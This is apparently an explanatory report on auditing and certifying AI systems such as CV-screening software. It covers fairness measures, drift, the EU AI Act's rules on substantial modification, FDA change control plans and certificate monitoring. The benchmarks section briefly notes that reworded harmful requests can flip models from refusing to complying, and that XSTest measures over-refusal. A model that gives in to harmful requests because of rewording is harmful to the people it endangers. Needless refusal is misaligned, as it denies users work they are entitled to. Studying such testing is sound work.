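The scheme owner has to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, and the choice should depend on how far anyone can trust the judgement of who is qualified. Equal error rates are a good criterion if "qualified" means holding a driving licence. But if it means that past recruiters liked similar candidates, a system with equal error rates may simply reproduce the recruiters' prejudices, so comparing selection rates is a useful check.

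### Missing demographic data

An auditor cannot calculate any of these measures without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Some companies guess gender or ethnicity from names, and wrong guesses tend to make a disparity look smaller.

Software that selects 40% of men and 30% of women has an impact ratio of 0.75. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the company guesses the sex of one person in five wrongly, the people recorded as men will have a selection rate of 38% and those recorded as women 32%. The ratio rises to 0.84, so the software appears to meet the four-fifths rule although it has not changed.

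The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, considers guessed data too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Instead, it suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. A survey gives better data on the people who answer, but they may differ from those who don't, so the auditor should also report the response rate.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A criterion might require a chatbot to refuse requests for help with violence. An auditor could save time by using a public benchmark with "safety" in its description, but these benchmarks measure different things. Kaur notes that SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice questions, and that the 250 safe prompts in XSTest measure whether a model refuses too much. A chatbot could therefore do well on both and still help somebody plan an attack.

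A benchmark on the right subject can also be too narrow if it tests only one wording of each request. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Auditors can guard against this by rephrasing each request in several ways, as long as they do not count the rephrased versions as independent tests in their report.

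### Models with no fixed use

A CV scorer has a population of inputs that an auditor can sample. A general-purpose model might score CVs for one customer and write computer code for another, so it has no single population of inputs and no single failure rate. The easiest solution is to certify the model for a named use, such as scoring CVs in English for office jobs, and make no claim about other uses.

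Testing a model only for its named use does not help if the criterion concerns a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, because an attacker will not keep to that use. Auditors instead try to get the model to show the ability. If they fail, either the model lacks the ability or the auditors were not skilled enough to elicit it. To address this, Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability.

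Suppose auditors find the ability in 90% of their attempts on dangerous models and raise a false alarm in 10% of their attempts on safe ones. An attempt is then nine times as likely to find nothing on a safe model as on a dangerous one. If they raised false alarms in 85% of their attempts on safe models, it would be only one and a half times as likely. A high success rate on dangerous models therefore doesn't by itself make a clean result convincing. When one expert adapts a hundred prompts to the model's replies, they count as a single attempt.

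### Suppliers who withhold evidence

The CV company may have built its software on a language model from a supplier that will not disclose its training data. The auditor can still test the finished product with queries, which is enough for the criterion on misreadings. But if the test CVs came from a public website, the supplier may have trained its model on them, and the auditor cannot check. Newly written CVs would avoid that problem, although they might not resemble real ones.

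Other criteria depend on evidence that the supplier has not provided. For example, a company cannot meet a requirement to know where its training data came from by relying on a supplier's promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Applying the same rule when a supplier withholds evidence seems fair, because the company chose the supplier, and it would give the company a reason to demand access to evidence in its next contract.

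### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited "several" providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. Its announcement (2024) does not give the exact number. The tools searched for candidates, scored CVs and interview answers, or assessed people through games. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors examined the same subjects at each provider, including accuracy and fairness, data minimisation, transparency, security and human review. They issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The providers accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part.

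Many providers already monitored accuracy and bias, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum. The ICO also found serious weaknesses:

- One provider had launched its tool without a formal accuracy test, relying on its being "at least better than random".
- One could not clearly show that it kept its training data apart from its test data.
- One had an outside organisation test for bias using only artificial data.
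- Several guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and some tools let recruiters filter people by such characteristics.
- Some collected far more personal data than they needed, including from millions of profiles on social media and job sites.

The ICO was relatively lenient about the untested tool because the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change. The ICO said "better than random" would usually not be enough for software that makes decisions by itself.

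In a 2025 entry for an international privacy award, the ICO described its findings more harshly, writing of "a startling lack of compliance" in some tools, whose judgements were "little better than estimation or guesswork". The audits provide limited support for the second claim. The ICO's auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and read design documents, specifications and management information, but its description of the method doesn't mention any tests of their own. They could establish that a provider had not measured its tool's accuracy, but not how accurate the tool was. In the same entry, the ICO called the methodology for auditing AI "still in its infancy".

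Auditors also learn little from providers' documents about how employers use a tool. The providers had designed the audited tools to support human decisions. But the ICO then spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably letting software make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. These conversations were voluntary and not an audit, and the employers may have used tools other than the audited ones. Still, an auditor checking a criterion on human review should watch recruiters at work, or at least examine how often they overrule the software.

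### The CertX scheme and newer trials

CertX, a Swiss certification body, worked with academic researchers to develop a scheme that relies more on technical tests. *AI Assessment in Practice* explains that the team drew the scheme's objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. For each objective, the scheme lists processes, documents or technical tests that can show compliance.

| Subject | Objectives | Ways to show compliance |
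|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

The team tried its methods on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. It could automate much of the work on reliability and transparency. For reliability, the scheme distinguishes ordinary inputs (for example, images the vehicle detector receives on a clear day), disturbed inputs (images in thick fog) and inputs from outside the system's intended conditions (images from an underground car park). The pipeline reruns the tests whenever somebody changes the model's code or data.

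Even some reliability requirements can be met with documentation alone. One objective requires the company to define performance metrics, justify its choice of them and state the performance it expects. Human oversight was harder to test because it depends on how people behave, and few established methods existed for measuring it. The team left fairness for a later version, noting that no fairness metric is universally accepted, and said that general-purpose models would need new requirements and methods. *AI Assessment in Practice* does not report whether either system would have earned a certificate, so the trial shows that the tests can be run but not that they distinguish good systems from bad ones.

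Newer trials have varied just as much. In the Carnegie Mellon pilots of 2026, the assessors relied on interviews and collected no performance data. At the other extreme, Levy and Perl tested an automatic braking system in a proof of concept that required no access to the model's internals. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of an image and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a normal curve to those figures to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold.

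The curve lets a tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, which the 3/*n* rule cannot do, but the tester must assume that the curve still fits at the extremes, where there are few data to check it. In earlier tests on small networks, the method came within 1% of exact calculations. If that means one percentage point, the error could be ten times as large as a limit of 1 in 1,000. The version for whole categories of images also starts only from images that the system classifies correctly, so a certificate would need to state the ordinary error rate as well. Otherwise, a braking system that missed one pedestrian in twenty could still get an excellent score, because the score would reflect only how consistently it recognised the other nineteen.

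## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

A test result applies to the version the auditor tested and the kinds of input the auditor sampled. The system and its inputs can both change years before the certificate expires.

### Four ways a certificate can go out of date

The CV company may retrain its software. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that regularly retrains its screening tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are the same kind as the old, but each version may treat some groups slightly better and others slightly worse.

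A supplier may change a model that the product depends on. If the CV software runs on another company's language model, a new version of that model can alter every score. Schnurr also describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and a second uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update that improves the first program can make the second less reliable, even if the second is unchanged.

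The people or data that the software meets may change, for instance when an employer starts recruiting for a different kind of job.

Finally, a customer may use the system for a new purpose. The retailer in Schnurr's example buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, with attendance and performance data that nobody has validated it on.

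The CV company decides when to retrain, but it may learn of the other changes late or not at all.

### How unchanged software can pass and then fail

Suppose a criterion requires the CV software to make the right decision for at least 94% of applicants. The software is right for 96% of applicants who upload a typed CV (group A) and 86% of those who photograph a paper one (group B). After the audit, a large customer starts hiring delivery drivers, and more applicants send photographs.

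| | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the audit | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95% | Pass |
| A year later | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 86% = 93% | Fail |

No code has changed, and the software is as accurate for each group as it was before. Engineers call this kind of shift "drift". Accuracy can also fall within a group through concept drift, where the right answer changes, for example because employers start to accept a new driving qualification that the software doesn't recognise.

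If *b* is the share of applicants in group B, the overall accuracy in per cent is

> 96 − 10*b*

so the software fails once more than 20% of applicants send photographs. The company can use this to make monitoring much cheaper. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that accuracy has dropped below 94% when it is really 93%, recruiters would have to check about 3,700 decisions by hand. To show with the same confidence that group B has passed 20% when it is really 30%, the company needs to look at only about 110 applications, and it just has to count the photographs. The shortcut works as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same, so somebody still has to check that from time to time.

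A scheme owner could avoid the problem by setting a threshold for each group. With a minimum of 90%, the software would have failed the first audit because of group B, but with a minimum of 85%, it would pass whatever the mix of groups.

### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

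Changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation.

| Change to the CV software | Is a new assessment due? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains it on newer applications | Probably not, if the company planned this and the results stay within the limits it assessed |
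| The supplier replaces the language model | Unclear, but likely if accuracy changes markedly and the company had not planned for it |
| More applicants send photographs | Apparently not, because nobody has changed the system |
| An employer uses it for promotions | Likely, especially if the employer adds new data |

The third row shows a gap in certification, since the software may no longer meet its criterion. The Act deals with such cases through post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects information on how the system performs in use and looks for problems that need correcting.

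An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and must assess it. The CV company must then give the employer the necessary information and technical access, but Schnurr finds no direct duty on the employer to tell the CV company about the change. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the employer does not have to repeat earlier tests of anything the modification does not affect.

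Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. The CV company could list "periodic improvements to the model" among its planned changes and later argue that almost any update was foreseen. Because the company assesses itself, no outsider has to approve that list before the product goes on sale. A precise list would be more convincing if a regulator later questioned an update. For instance, if employers can adjust the cut-off score, the company could test the software across the whole range of settings and block any outside it.

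As of June 2026, the European Commission had yet to publish guidance on substantial modification. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk. Schnurr wants the guidance on substantial modification to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software in the EU, and warns that a very broad definition would discourage companies from improving their products. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition.

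Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Suppose the CV software finds 90 of every 100 qualified applicants, and the company treats an update that misses one more as minor. After ten such updates, the software might find only 80. Comparing every version with the one originally assessed would prevent this.

### The FDA's change control plans

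The maker of a medical device that contains AI must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, a federal statute has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, so that the FDA can review planned changes before the device goes on sale. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again.

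According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025) that the FDA recommends a "limited number" of specific modifications, so a general promise to improve the model would not be enough. The law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) that the maker needs a new submission if a change falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests.

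Few makers had adopted such plans by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA only finalised its guidance on them in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The figure does not show how many makers have changed a device under their plan.

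### A plan in use

IMVARIA is one maker that has done so. Its software, Fibresolve, reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, describes the software's first update.

The plan defines the types of modification IMVARIA may make. IMVARIA made one, adding a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the original version.

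IMVARIA tested the new version against the original's targets, which were to detect significantly more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear significantly more than 80% of those without it. The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the original, meaning that IMVARIA could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more on either measure. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.

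| | Original version | New version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected (of 83) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared (of 217) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so the new version passed. They also include zero, so the test did not show that it was better than the old one.

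IMVARIA would have needed a new submission if the update had failed these tests or gone beyond the plan.

The plan is much more precise than anything the AI Act requires of the CV company, and IMVARIA guarded against gradual decline by comparing the new version with the one the FDA had authorised. But the margin is generous, and with enough test patients, a version that detected five percentage points fewer cases could still pass. Both versions also read the same 300 patients' scans, from collections dating from 2005 to 2018. Using the same scans makes the comparison fair, but scans this old can't show whether either version has become less accurate on today's patients and scanners.

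A scheme for CV software could adopt the format and correct both weaknesses:

> The company may retrain the model every six months on applications for the kinds of job the certificate already covers, but shall not add new types of input. Before each release, the auditor shall test the new version on applications from the past three months. The company may release the new version if, in each group, it finds at least 80% of qualified applicants and its rate is no more than two percentage points below that of the originally certified version on the same applications. Otherwise, the company shall not release it, and the certification body shall review the certificate.

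### Expiry, surveillance, retesting and monitoring

A change plan covers only the changes that somebody expects. Schemes rely on other checks to catch the rest:

| Check | Cost | Who usually does it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reassessment when the certificate expires | High, but rare | An outside assessor | Anything that goes wrong and harms people before then |
| Surveillance audit | Moderate, usually every year | An outside assessor | Faults that do not appear in the records it samples |
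| Periodic retesting | Rises with the number and difficulty of the tests | An outside tester | Problems between tests, and inputs that the tests leave out |
| Continuous monitoring | High to set up, then low per decision | The auditee | Anything the auditee does not measure, and errors that nobody recognises |

Certificates expire after a fixed period that varies by scheme. Under the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III, such as biometrics, and five years for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A GDPR certificate lasts up to three years and a ForHumanity certificate one. The Article 44 limits do not affect the CV company, because it assesses itself and has no notified body's certificate to renew.

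If the software scores 10,000 applicants a month, the fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% adds 200 wrong decisions a month. If the fall happens at a random point between two checks and the next check catches it, the lower accuracy lasts for half the interval on average. This produces an average of 4,800 extra wrong decisions with a check every four years, 1,200 with a yearly check, and 300 with quarterly retesting like AIUC-1's.

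Frequent retesting helps only if the auditor updates the test sample as the applicants change. An auditor who reused the original sample, with its 10% of photographs, would get 95% every quarter and miss the problem. A surveillance audit that examined only the company's procedures could miss it too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes combining the methods. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes quickly. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they are no longer met. For the CV software, the certificate could read: "This result applies to version 4.2, as long as no more than 20% of applicants send photographs." An employer could check both conditions without waiting for the auditor.

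### Whether monitoring hands the audit back to the auditee

The obvious weakness of continuous monitoring is that the company usually runs it. The company chooses what to measure, sets the level that triggers an alert and keeps the logs. If photographs are causing problems, it could leave them out of the figures. An independent audit would then gradually become self-assessment, while employers would still see an outside body's name on the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns about companies "checking their own homework".

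Its supporters can reply that a company may collect the data without judging them. The auditor can set the measures and alert levels in advance, receive the logs directly, and make sure the company cannot change the rules without notice. The auditor can also submit test CVs under invented names and check whether they appear in the logs with the correct scores. Random back-checks, like those that improved pollution audits in Gujarat, would give the company another reason to report honestly.

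This reply works well for facts that a machine can record, such as the software's version, the share of photographs or the selection rate. It is weaker for accuracy, because somebody has to decide which applicants were qualified, and an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Monitoring should therefore supplement outside tests without reducing their number.

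### Warnings, suspension and withdrawal

When a check reveals a problem, ForHumanity's rules allow the certification body to first send a written warning that states the remedy it expects and the deadline. Grounds for a warning include concept drift, missing records, and failure to keep monitoring the system or to meet agreed performance thresholds. The body may withdraw the certificate if the company does not fix the problem, or after fraud, action by a regulator or a successful lawsuit over the certified system.

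The rules leave these decisions to the certification body and do not specify how much drift is acceptable. Two bodies could therefore treat the same fall in accuracy differently. A scheme owner could prevent this by setting thresholds, for example a warning when accuracy falls below 94% and suspension when it falls below 92%.

Notified bodies have less discretion, because Article 44 of the AI Act obliges them to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate when the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The response must be proportionate, the body must give reasons, and an appeal must be available. A notified body could, for instance, restrict a face recognition system's certificate to indoor gates and exclude poorly lit streets. It must also report every refusal, restriction, suspension or withdrawal to the national authority responsible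 for notified bodies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*.

A certifier may have these powers but rarely use them, as TRUSTe did with its privacy seals. A certifier that withdraws a certificate usually loses a client, and its own visits may not reveal the fault, as happened with PIP's breast implants. Complaints from outsiders are therefore an important trigger for review, and ForHumanity lists a complaint among the events that may require recertification.

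Suspension also creates a practical problem for employers that use the software. If an update caused the fault, they can go back to the previous version. If drift caused it, the previous version may be no better, and recruiters may have to read the photographed CVs themselves until the company fixes the software.

### When the criteria change

A system can stay the same while the scheme owner raises the standard. ForHumanity expects companies to comply with the current version of its criteria but gives them until their next annual audit to adapt to changes. A company certified the day before a revision could therefore keep its certificate for almost a year without meeting the new rules. With a four-year certificate, the same approach could leave old criteria in use for almost four years.

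It is fair to give companies some time to rebuild and retest their products, but how much depends on why the criteria were revised. If the scheme owner starts requiring software to find 85% of qualified applicants instead of 80%, companies can reasonably wait for their next audit. If researchers discover that software can pass the test while rejecting nearly everyone over fifty, the scheme owner should require a retest within weeks. ForHumanity could set that deadline itself, unless a regulator has approved the criteria.

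Official procedures can be slow, as with EN 18286 and ADISA's revised criteria. Meanwhile, an employer may be comparing two valid certificates based on different tests. Each certificate should therefore state which version of the criteria the auditor used, and the scheme owner should publish the date after which certificates under the old version are no longer valid.
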